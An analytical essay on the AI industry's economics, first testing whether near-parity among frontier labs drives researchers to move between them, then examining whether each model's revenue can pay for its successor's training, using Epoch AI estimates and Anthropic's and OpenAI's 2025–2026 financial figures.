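In the summer of 2023 no other lab had a model as good as GPT-4, so a researcher who left OpenAI could not work on an equally good model elsewhere. Three years later the same researcher could move to Anthropic and work on a model that was practically level with OpenAI's. One hypothesis is that having several labs near the frontier causes a larger share of their researchers to move between them each year than would move if one lab were far ahead. The comparison holds the labs' wealth, growth and locations fixed, but not pay, because closeness may get researchers to move partly by leading to higher offers.

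### Why a tie might raise movement

A researcher gives up less by leaving when the other lab's models are just as good. The problems and scale of the work are similar, so most of the researcher's experience still applies. If the old lab were a year ahead, the researcher would spend much of the first year rebuilding what former colleagues already had. But similarity also reduces what researchers can gain by moving. Nobody has a reason to leave one lab for an identical one, so similar work only makes it easier for some other difference, such as pay, to draw people away.

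A close race may also make each researcher worth more to a lab. Suppose two labs compete to have the best model, and a lab's chance of leading, p, follows a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses for benchmark scores:

p = σ(k × gap)

The gap is the lab's capability minus its rival's, and k describes how reliably the more capable lab ends up in front. The slope of the curve gives the value of a small improvement:

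change in p per point of capability = k × p × (1 − p)

The same contribution is worth about 2.8 times as much to a lab in a tie as to a lab with a 90% chance of leading, because p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 at 90%. If k is 0.5, a lab has a 90% chance when it is 4.4 points ahead. A researcher who adds 0.2 points would then raise the chance of leading by 2.5 percentage points in a tie and by 0.9 percentage points at the lab that is 4.4 points ahead. If leading is worth $10 billion, those contributions are worth $250 million and $90 million.

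The effect is weaker when more labs are evenly matched. With four equal labs, p × (1 − p) is 0.19 for each, and with eight it is 0.11, barely above the 0.09 for a dominant leader. The curve also assumes that a lab gains only by being first. But the second-best lab also earns a lot, and if revenue rises smoothly with quality, a researcher's contribution is worth about the same whatever the gap between labs. The true multiple is therefore probably well below 2.8.

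### Why pay might rise instead

In a two-lab race for a fixed prize, a researcher is worth as much to the current employer as to the rival, because a move that lowers one lab's chance of leading by three percentage points raises the other's by the same amount. When the labs are tied, the researcher is worth more to both, so the rival bids more, the employer matches the bid, and the researcher stays, with higher pay.

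Lazear (1984), in *Raids and Offer-Matching*, worked out when bidding of this kind leads a worker to change employers. In the model, a worker is worth M, their general skill, to the rival and M + S to the current employer, where S is how much better the worker suits the current job. S is negative if the rival's job suits the worker better. The current employer announces a wage, W, the rival may bid more, and the two then take turns bidding until one drops out. Each firm has probability P of knowing what the worker is worth to it.

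A rival that doesn't know should never bid, because it would win mainly when a well-informed employer had decided that the worker wasn't worth the price. An employer that doesn't know should match every bid, because the bid itself is a sign that the worker is good. The worker therefore moves only if both firms are informed, M is above W and S is negative. With M spread evenly between 0 and 1, and S as likely to be negative as positive, this gives:

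probability of a move = P² × (1 − W) / 2

If a closer race adds the same amount to a worker's value at both firms, S doesn't change, and the same people are still better suited to the rival. Moves can still increase for a while, because the employer set W before the increase in value. In one of Lazear's worked cases, P is 0.9, W is 0.334 and 27% of workers move. If every worker's value then rises by 0.1, the share who move rises to 31%, but it returns to 27% once the employer raises W by 0.1. On this account, a closer race makes more people move for a while and raises pay permanently.

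The effect lasts longer if closeness multiplies the value of researchers' contributions, as the logistic argument implies, because the costs of moving don't grow with it. A researcher who moves may lose unvested shares, sit out a non-compete clause and need months to learn new systems. Suppose each researcher's work would be worth somewhere between $10 million less and $10 million more at the rival, spread evenly, and a move costs $6 million. Then 20% of researchers are worth moving. If a tie between the labs makes all contributions worth 2.8 times as much, these differences grow by the same factor, and the share rises to 39%. Matching offers can't prevent these moves, since the rival has more to gain. But this version of the hypothesis requires large differences in how well people suit each lab, and labs that do similar work may not differ much.

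Close competition can also make an employer try harder to keep people who know its methods. *Foreign Direct Investment and Spillovers through Workers Mobility*, by Fosfuri, Motta and Ronde, models a multinational company that trains a local worker in its technology. Afterwards, either a local firm hires the worker or the multinational pays the worker more to stay. The same choice arises between AI labs. Suppose a training method earns a lab $100 million while no other lab has it. If a rival with the same customers learned the method, competition might reduce each lab's earnings from it to $40 million. The employer would lose $60 million and the rival would gain only $40 million, so the employer would outbid the rival and keep the researcher. If the labs served different customers and could each earn $70 million, the employer would lose only $30 million while the rival gained $70 million,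 so the researcher would move. Labs with equally good models usually want the same customers, which counts against the hypothesis that closeness causes researchers to move.

Start-ups often can't match a rival's offer, and neither can an established company when the rival is offering shares before going public. If Anthropic offers $10 million in shares and the researcher expects them to triple, Google would have to pay about $30 million to compete, even if it thinks the researcher is too optimistic.

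Other employers refuse to match outside offers. *To match or not to match?* explains that this can be sensible because staff who know that such offers bring raises will put more effort into getting them. People also move for reasons unrelated to money. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) include this in a model of offer-matching by giving each worker who finds a vacancy a random personal preference for or against moving.

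Whether researchers move also depends on what outside employers know about them. Lazear gives the example of an employer who learns how good an economist is by reading a published paper. In the worked case above, cutting P from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the share who move from 27% to 7%. By that reasoning, Google DeepMind's limits on publishing should have made its less famous researchers harder to poach, though rivals already knew about people like John Jumper.

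### What the other explanations predict

At least four other explanations could account for the same moves. The table sets out what each predicts.

| Explanation | Who loses researchers | Where they go | When moves increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | All labs near the frontier | Labs with similar models, in both directions | When gaps shrink |
| Falling behind | Labs losing ground | Labs that are ahead | After a rival pulls away |
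| Laggards buying talent | Leading labs | Rich labs further back | After a disappointing model |
| Share gains | Companies already listed | Labs about to list | Before a listing |
| Mission, managers or commercial refocusing | Labs that change course | Wherever suits the person, including start-ups | After a reorganisation or change of policy |

Economists have done the most direct work on hiring talent to catch up. *Productivity Spillovers through Labor Mobility in Search Equilibrium* (Heggedal, Moen and Preugschat, 2015) models firms that can either innovate themselves or imitate by hiring a worker from a firm that has already innovated. If firms can't commit to long-term wage contracts, the model produces too much imitation and too little innovation.

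The direction of moves most clearly separates closeness from the other explanations. If people move because two labs are alike, a good number should go each way, whereas the other explanations mostly predict moves in one direction. The next table shows how far behind the leader each lab was at the time of its best-known moves. The gaps come from Epoch AI's index as it stood on 1 September 2026, converted to months at 14 points a year.

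| Lab and date | Best released model | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, June 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 12 |
| xAI, August 2025 | Grok 4 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Anthropic, average for 2025 | various | 4.7 | 4 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, January 2026 | none | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9 | 7 |

### Moves across wide gaps

Meta was about a year behind when it began its hiring campaign, and some of its best-known recruits came from OpenAI, which was then in the lead. If closeness between labs caused researchers to move, we would expect few moves between two labs so far apart. The usual explanation, that Meta was buying talent to catch up, fits these moves much better.

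The tie argument is especially poor at explaining why Meta made the largest offers. With the same figures as before, a researcher worth $250 million to a lab in a tie would be worth only about $700,000 to a lab 14.5 points behind, because such a small contribution would hardly change its chance of leading. Meta's offers make more sense if it valued its recruits as a group. If 50 recruits could together bring the lab level with one rival, its chance of leading would rise from almost nothing to 50%, which would be worth about $5 billion, or $100 million per recruit. On this curve, large improvements by a lab that is far behind can be valuable, as can small improvements by a lab in a tie. So even if the curve describes the race correctly, high pay for researchers doesn't show that the labs are close.

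Meta also hired from companies that had no model to compare. Safe Superintelligence hadn't released a product when its co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in June 2025, after Meta tried and failed to buy the company. Verdict reports a rumour that Andrew Tulloch's move from Thinking Machines Lab followed a similar rejected bid. In these cases, Meta may have hired a founder because it couldn't buy the company.

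Barret Zoph and Luke Metz moved from a company far behind the frontier to one at the front when they returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in January 2026. At the time, Thinking Machines' only product was a tool for adjusting existing language models. It released its own models in July, and the better one was 12.3 points behind the leader. In October, its two models scored 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the top five entries scored between 54 and 58, according to FutureSearch. Before Zoph and Metz returned, about 20 people had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, which had not yet built anything.

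These departures from OpenAI weren't unusual. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) estimates that the founders of Thinking Machines had spent an average of three to four years at OpenAI before leaving, and Anthropic's founders two to four. These averages leave out everyone who stayed, so they can't be used to calculate a departure rate. Both groups started new companies instead of joining a rival lab at a similar level, which closeness between labs doesn't explain.

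### Google DeepMind in 2026

DeepMind hired fewer people per departure as Google's models got closer to the front, which at first looks like evidence that closeness between labs causes researchers to move. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. Google's best model on the index was then PaLM 2-L, which was 11.5 points behind GPT-4. That gap was nearly two years at the slower pace of progress then, though PaLM 2-L's score is very uncertain. By August 2026, DeepMind was hiring about two people per departure, and Google was less than five months behind.

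The changes between those dates suggest that researchers may leave because their lab is falling behind. Google led the index for about three weeks in late 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, and in February 2026 it was still only 1.6 points behind. By June, when Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced that they were leaving, it was 7.9 points behind. Anyone who decided to leave that spring had watched Google lose ground quickly. If closeness causes departures, they should have been highest around the turn of the year, whereas if falling behind causes them, they should have been highest in the summer. The published ratios for 2023 and 2026 can't show which is right, but Zeki Data's figures for the quarters in between might.

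Besides low morale and rivals' pay, the five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan mentioned frustration over Google's place in the race and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they listed. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly … were asked to build products for Google". This supports the idea that people left because of the shift towards products, as does a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors within a year. But Zeki found that DeepMind was gaining ground in machine learning for science, and if the shift had been the main cause of departures, the scientists should have been the ones to leave.

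The circumstances of departures vary, even within one month. Shortly before Shazeer left, Google moved computing power from one of his projects to a team in London, according to Love, Mascarenhas and Metz in *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic*. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on Gemini 2.5, said he was joining Anthropic to work on AI safety, according to Outlook Business in *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*.

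Most of those who left DeepMind for a direct rival went to Anthropic or OpenAI. Both had better models and were preparing to list, so it is unclear whether the better lab or its shares attracted them. The 21% who went to Meta are more informative, because Meta had been a listed company for years. From August 2025 until early April 2026, Meta's best released model was between 13 and 22 points behind Google's. Researchers who moved to Meta in those months were joining a lab that was well behind, most likely because of Meta's cash.

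### Labs close to the front

xAI is the best case for the hypothesis. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, the model was 0.6 points behind the leader, or about two weeks. GPT-5 widened the gap to 3.1 points in August. The eight departures to OpenAI that led to xAI's lawsuit came at around that time. Closeness predicts moves like these, but it also predicts fewer of them in the spring, when xAI's best model was about 8 points behind, and there is no comparable count for those months.

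It is also hard to establish that xAI was close. In August 2026, its Grok 4.6 was 4.9 points, or about four months, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's index. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both models at 61. Depending on the index, a researcher choosing between the two companies could have considered them level or months apart.

Anthropic had the highest ratio of arrivals to departures in 2025, at 22 to 1, but it never led Epoch AI's index that year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had held first place for 84 days from June 2024, and no Anthropic model led again until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Having the best model overall therefore can't explain Anthropic's high ratio.

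Anthropic was fairly close, with an average gap of four months over the year. But Google was closer, at 3.6 points or about three months, and DeepMind engineers were far more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for DeepMind. OpenAI led for most of 2025 and hired only 5.7 people per departure. Movement between OpenAI and Anthropic was also mostly one-way, by eight to one in SignalFire's figures. If two labs lost people to each other because they were alike, the exchange should be closer to even.

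An overall index may be the wrong measure of what attracts researchers. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their general scores predicted. A researcher who wanted to build coding agents may already have seen Anthropic as the leader in 2025.

Anthropic's shares are another likely reason, since their value rose more than sevenfold between June and December of that year. Newcomer also linked the moves of 2026 to the upcoming listings of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's listing should help separate the two explanations. If the share gains mattered most, fewer researchers should join the company from rivals afterwards, even if Claude stays at the front.

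Staff who joined OpenAI between 2021 and early 2023 left at a rate of about 18% a year, over a period that included GPT-4's long lead. For 2025, when Google and Anthropic were only months behind, estimates of the departure rate among OpenAI's researchers range from 11% to 21%. The comparison is rough because these figures cover different groups of staff, and they could hide a moderate change. But they don't show the clear rise that would follow if closeness caused researchers to move.

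### How moves change the gap

Researchers' moves can also narrow the gap between labs. Meta's first model after its hiring campaign, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 and was 6 points behind the leader, compared with 14.5 the previous June. Between April 2025 and April 2026 Meta's best score rose by 19.5 points, while the frontier rose by about 14. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so the hiring can't explain all of its gain. Most of the hiring came before the gap narrowed, but someone who looked only at 2026 would see a lab fairly near its rivals with many of their former employees, and might wrongly conclude that closeness had drawn them there.

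Departures can widen a gap too. Before Shazeer left Google, he was working on a new model design that had shown promising results, according to Love and colleagues. If his departure delays that work, Google will fall further behind, and someone looking at the data later may mistake the wider gap for the reason he left.

Hiring distorts a simple comparison of researcher movement with the gaps between labs. When laggards hire from leaders, movement appears more common at small gaps, while hiring by leaders from laggards makes it appear more common at large ones. Nobody knows which effect is larger among frontier labs.

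### A study that could settle the question

A better test would count the researchers who move from each lab to each other lab every month, and relate those flows to the gap between the two labs several months earlier. Using the earlier gap means that the moves can't have caused it, though researchers who know about unreleased models may still act before the public gap changes. The yearly networks that Li and colleagues built could serve as a model, though the new study would have to treat DeepMind separately from Alphabet. For a move from lab A to lab B, the calculation could take this form:

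log(expected moves) = log(researchers at A) + usual level for the pair + β × |gap| + δ × (B's capability − A's capability) + controls

Here |gap| is the size of the difference in capability, whichever lab is ahead. The hypothesis predicts a negative β. If β were −0.05, a gap five points wider would mean 22% fewer moves. The second term, δ, measures the direction of moves, and would be positive if people mostly leave for labs that are ahead and negative if labs that are behind mostly hire from the leaders. The usual level for each pair accounts for lasting ties, such as those between OpenAI and Anthropic.

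The controls would include differences in pay, the expected rise in the value of each lab's shares, the growth of B's headcount, and how many researchers at the two labs work in the same city. They would also include past hiring, because Li and colleagues found that American companies that had already hired many AI workers attracted slightly more than a proportional share of later ones.

If closeness makes labs bid more for researchers, and higher bids make people move, then controlling for pay and share value removes part of the effect being measured. Analysts should therefore run the calculation both with and without these two controls. If β is clearly negative only when pay is left out, that would suggest that closeness affects moves through money.

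The labs' accountants and lawyers would be a useful comparison group. They have the same reasons as researchers to want valuable shares, but they contribute little to a model's capability. If the gap between labs predicts their moves as strongly as it predicts researchers' moves, the gap is probably a proxy for something else, such as a company's general prospects.

Each move should be dated from the day the researcher resigns or announces it, not the day they start the new job. Jumper's non-compete clause, for example, will probably keep him from starting at Anthropic until 2027, according to Outlook Business. Releases that surprised other labs would be especially useful because they change the gap suddenly, so moves before and after the release can be clearly compared.

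If a close race makes researchers everywhere more willing to move, comparing pairs of labs will not reveal it, because the effect will appear in all pairs at once. The study would therefore also have to compare periods, for example by relating the total rate of movement to the number of labs within three points of the leader. The frontier has been crowded for only a few years, so there would be little evidence of this kind for some time.

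The main practical obstacle is the small number of recorded moves. Eight labs form 56 directed pairs, but one survey of press reports found only 68 direct moves in about 20 months. If gaps typically vary by about four points, 68 moves would give β a standard error of at least 0.03, too large to distinguish an effect of −0.05 from zero with confidence. With 1,000 moves, the standard error could fall below 0.01. Zeki's records of 20,900 people might contain that many moves over several years, but the firm would have to break them down by month and pair of labs.

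## How one model pays for the next training run

OpenAI and Anthropic both made large operating losses in 2025 while bidding for researchers and ordering more chips. In August 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued on Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, that losses like these can hide a good business.

### Amodei's argument

Suppose a lab spends $100 million in 2023 to train a model. The model brings in $200 million in 2024, but that year the lab also spends $1 billion on its successor. The successor brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the lab spends $10 billion on the model after that.

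| Year | Revenue from the last model | Spending on the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $100 million | –$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | –$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion |

The company loses more every year, even though each of its first two models earned twice what it cost to train. The Decoder quotes Amodei making the same point: "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year." The losses appear because ordinary accounts subtract the cost of training the next, much more expensive model from the current model's income.

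The losses in this example come entirely from growth. If each model earns r times its training cost, and each costs g times as much as the one before, then:

result for the year = (r/g − 1) × that year's training bill

With r at 2 and g at 10, the company loses 80 cents for every dollar it spends on training. If training costs only doubled with each run, it would break even, and if they stopped growing, its profit would equal its training bill.

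Amodei expects the growth to end in one of two ways. Models may become too large to grow further, leaving the lab with a large and very profitable business. Or they may stop improving, and the lab will have wasted a lot of money on one last run. In his example, the first two models make a combined profit of $1.1 billion, so a failed $10 billion run would lose about nine times that amount.

The argument also depends on revenue keeping up with training costs. Amodei expects it to because, he says, a drug company, for example, will often pay about ten times as much for a model that works like a clever PhD student as for one that works like a clever undergraduate. He sells these models and is reporting what customers say, but Anthropic's revenue did grow roughly tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025.

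Amodei called the example "cartoonish" because it left out the cost of inference. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, including inference. At a gross margin of 50%, the first model's $200 million of revenue leaves $100 million, which just covers the cost of training it. At 30%, it leaves $60 million, and the model loses $40 million.

### The payback condition

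Call a model's development cost F, its monthly gross profit m, and its useful life in months L. The model repays its own development if:

m × L ≥ F

It pays for a successor that costs g times as much only if:

m × L ≥ g × F

A model that cost $3 billion and makes a gross profit of $500 million a month earns back its cost in six months. If its successor costs three times as much, the first model has to sell at that rate for 18 months to pay for it. Models now hold the lead for weeks, though they can still sell well once they lose it.

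A rival's release shortens L. Suppose the rival releases a better model after four months. If every customer switches, the first model has earned $2 billion and the lab never recovers the remaining $1 billion. If half of them switch, monthly gross profit falls to $250 million and the lab needs eight months to recover the model's cost instead of six. The lab could cut its price to keep more customers, but that lowers m.

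A price cut takes a larger share of gross profit when the gross margin is low. Unless sales rise, a 10% cut removes a third of gross profit at a 30% margin and about 12% at an 85% margin.

F is hard to determine. Final training runs account for less than half of research compute spending at the companies Denain and Wu studied, so a model can earn back the cost of its final training run without covering the cost of the experiments that led to it. L is uncertain too, because most customers move to the lab's next model when it is released, and nobody can say which of the two models earned their later payments.

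### What GPT-5 earned

In January 2026 Epoch AI tested Amodei's claim on OpenAI's GPT-5, and in March it revised the figures. Outsiders cannot see what a single model earns, so Epoch counted all of OpenAI's sales while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December. Epoch estimated the costs from press reports and assumptions, for example that 40% of staff pay went to running models and the rest to developing them.

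OpenAI took in about $6 billion over the four months and spent about $4 billion on inference. That left a gross profit of $2 billion, a margin of about 30% (90% interval: 25% to 45%). Staff pay of $1 billion, marketing of $0.5 billion and administration of $0.2 billion used up nearly all of that. OpenAI therefore roughly broke even before paying for research or giving Microsoft about 20% of its revenue.

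The study counted OpenAI's research spending between the releases of o3, its previous reasoning model, in April and GPT-5 in August as the development cost. This was about $5 billion, two and a half times the gross profit. At a gross profit of $0.5 billion a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to pay back that spending. Epoch AI partly blames competition for GPT-5's short life, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within about three months.

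The conclusion depends on a choice of dates, as Epoch AI acknowledges. GPT-5 also drew on earlier work on reasoning models, and some of the $5 billion went toward later models. Extending the period to include GPT-5.2 didn't change the result. By March 2026 the combined gross profit had reached about $4 billion, against development costs of more than $7 billion.

GPT-5's revenue was higher than its research bill, so it was profitable by the measure in Amodei's example. It fell short only when Epoch AI also subtracted the cost of inference. Nearly half of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 went to free ChatGPT users. Without them, GPT-5's gross profit over its four months would have been about $4 billion, still less than the $5 billion research bill, and OpenAI would have lost its main way of finding new subscribers.

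Research carries over to later models, but allowing for this narrows GPT-5's shortfall without closing it, at least with the numbers used here. Suppose 60% of the $5 billion should count towards GPT-5's successors. GPT-5 would then have to earn back only $2 billion, which it did. But by the same rule, it would also have to earn back 60% of what the previous generation cost. If that generation cost half as much, this adds $1.5 billion, and GPT-5 falls short again. Epoch AI adds that an unprofitable model can still be a good investment if it helps the lab attract customers and persuade investors to pay for a better one.

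### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus allows a better test because the figures come from the company. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Only $2.38 billion of that spending went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free use of Claude took at most $640 million. That left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

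On these figures, Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after serving costs, up from 12% a year earlier. The 85% leaves out the cost of free use, which Epoch AI included for OpenAI, but counting it lowers the margin only to about 81%. Most of the difference from GPT-5 is probably because Anthropic's customers are mainly businesses that pay by use. A chip shortage may also have raised the margin. Anthropic says demand exceeded the compute it had, so it couldn't have spent much more on serving customers.

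The gross profit of $13.9 billion was 2.3 times the estimated compute bill for training and research. Most of that bill was for future models, so income from Claude paid for the computing behind its successors. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million in the half-year because it also had to cover salaries, share-based pay, marketing and the fees of the cloud companies that resell Claude.

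Anthropic reported third-quarter results on 2 November. Revenue rose 47% to $16.96 billion, after growing 144% in the second quarter, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

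The adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, was 15%, rather than the 11% the press had reported before the filing. Compute cost nearly $10 billion in the quarter, according to Epoch AI, more than in the whole first half of the year.

The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion for the quarter and $104 billion for nine months. But $94 billion of the nine-month loss was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The adjustment arose mostly because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the same nine months, Sacra reports.

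Anthropic no longer fits the pattern in Amodei's example. In 2025 it lost roughly $8 billion, or about $1.76 for every dollar of revenue, according to the economics newsletter econjared. In the first nine months of 2026 its operating loss was about $1.3 billion. Its compute bill was a little over four times as high as a year earlier, but its revenue was 13 times as high.

### How OpenAI and Google pay

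OpenAI still loses more every year. Its operating loss for 2025 was $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It lost as much again in the second and third quarters of 2026 combined.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
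| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | –109% |
| Adjusted operating result | about +$2.5 billion | –$10.9 billion |

OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that pay included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.60 in 2025. The loss is still growing, but more slowly than revenue.

The two revenue figures aren't fully comparable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales of this kind, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Partner fees and marketing together took about 19% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Even if all of that went to partner fees and the share stayed the same, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue after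 fees would have been about $13.7 billion, still well above OpenAI's.

OpenAI's sales can't yet pay for its next models. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than OpenAI's record quarterly revenue. Advertising in ChatGPT helps only a little. In August it was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, as Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027, and in November it was completing a private funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion.

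Google can pay for DeepMind largely out of its advertising profits. In February its parent company, Alphabet, projected capital spending of up to $185 billion for 2026, according to Fortune (2026). This is nearly three times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, though the money also pays for data centres that serve cloud customers and Google's other products. Unlike an independent lab, Google can also earn a return on a better Gemini model by keeping people on its search engine, which protects advertising revenue even if nobody pays for the model directly.

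Google also earns money when a competitor trains a large model. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, and Google owns part of Anthropic, so Google gets back some of what it loses when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini.

### Ordering compute before the revenue exists

Anthropic buys much of its compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it. The chips it used under long-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026 cost about $5 billion. It probably ordered many of them in the first nine months of 2025, when its revenue totaled about $2.5 billion. The orders were a bet on future demand, which then grew much faster than the compute bill. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

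A lab can order too little compute or too much. Suppose it reserves $40 billion of compute for next year and then needs half as much again. If short-term compute costs 50% more, filling the gap costs $30 billion instead of $20 billion, and the lab loses $10 billion of profit. If revenue is only $25 billion, the lab still owes $40 billion and has to find the other $15 billion, plus its salaries, elsewhere. Ordering too much could destroy a company without large financial reserves, which is why Amodei has defended ordering cautiously.

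In December 2025 Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. The following spring taekim argued, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, that Sam Altman had been right to order more compute and that Anthropic would suffer for underestimating demand. The $5 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the third quarter supports this criticism. But Anthropic came close to breaking even that quarter and OpenAI did not, so Anthropic's caution doesn't seem to have been the more expensive mistake so far.

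Anthropic has since become much less cautious. By November it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, under agreements that run as late as 2045. It may owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Of the main total, $70 billion is due within 12 months, about as much as Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion is due before the end of 2030.

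That works out at about $105 billion a year, so Anthropic's revenue has to rise by more than half to cover these bills, and that would leave nothing for salaries or the cloud companies' fees. Revenue will reach that level in the first half of 2027 if it keeps growing by 47% a quarter, but it would take more than a year at 10% a quarter.

Of the $518 billion of commitments that Anthropic had disclosed in October, about 80% was under contracts that it couldn't cancel or had to pay for whether or not it used the capacity, according to 24 часа's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, citing Reuters. The main exception is the agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion. Cancelling it in 2027 would save Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity.

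Lenders have paid for some of Anthropic's equipment before the company had the revenue to buy it. In November 2025, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. In the largest deal, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google-designed chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt.

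Most of the debt that Broadcom guarantees pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The lenders without the guarantee also get repaid last, so the gap in rates overstates what the guarantee is worth. Investors were still willing to lend billions without a supplier's guarantee against the sales of models that Anthropic hadn't yet built.

### Why a lab pays for the next run anyway

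Money that a lab has already spent shouldn't affect its decision about the next model. What matters is how much more it will earn with the new model than without it:

gross profit from the new model − gross profit the old one would still have made ≥ cost of the new model

Suppose the new model costs $10 billion and should bring in a gross profit of $12 billion. Without a rival, the old model might earn $8 billion over the same period, so the new one would add only $4 billion and the lab would do better to wait. If a rival is about to release something better, the old model might earn only $1 billion. The new one would then add $11 billion and be worth building, whether or not the old one ever earned back its cost.

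If two labs reason this way, each spends $10 billion to avoid losing customers to the other. If their new models are equally good, most customers stay where they were, and each lab may earn less than the $12 billion it expected. Still, each would have been worse off if it alone had waited. Amodei described the strain in February 2026, saying that Anthropic was "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

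Earlier orders for compute also make the next run look cheaper. If $6 billion of the run's $10 billion cost is for chips the lab must pay for anyway, cancelling the run saves only $4 billion, unless the lab can use the chips to serve customers or rent them out. A lab therefore makes much of the decision when it orders the chips, a year or more before it knows how well the current model will sell.

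Investors give labs another reason to keep spending. In April 2026 OpenAI sent them a letter presenting its computing capacity as an advantage over Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Within about a week Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon for computing capacity, and Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more. Investors who expect the leading labs to earn far more later may see a large order for chips as a sign of strength, even if it worsens financial results for the next few years.

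Anthropic's stock market listing in November showed how much money a lab can raise on this expectation. The company received about $79.4 billion, and its value rose from $1.5 trillion to around $2 trillion on the first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were for sale. Mowshowitz calculated in October that Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand. Together the two sums would cover about two years of its commitments, at their average rate up to 2030, so it could survive a model that never paid for itself.

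Some of the labs' investors are also their suppliers. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of the shares in Anthropic's offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Anthropic rents many Nvidia chips, so some of that money will probably go back to Nvidia. Purchases like this are weaker evidence of a lab's prospects than purchases by investors who sell nothing to the lab.

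### Falling prices and cheaper models

Sceptics doubt that m × L will ever match the cost of the next model. Scott Bickley, an adviser at the research firm Infotech, told Rubio-Licht that labs need higher effective prices, cheaper serving or equipment that stays useful for longer. He said a lab that can't manage at least two of these will keep needing outside money.

Prices are mostly falling. In September Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through a lower price and partly through greater efficiency. Anthropic says it kept its margins, but at the same percentage margin and 40% less revenue per task, it has to sell two-thirds more tasks to make the same gross profit.

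Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*). This growth may not last. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents became good enough for wide use around the end of 2025, and that the jump in revenue could settle down quickly, as it did after the launch of ChatGPT.

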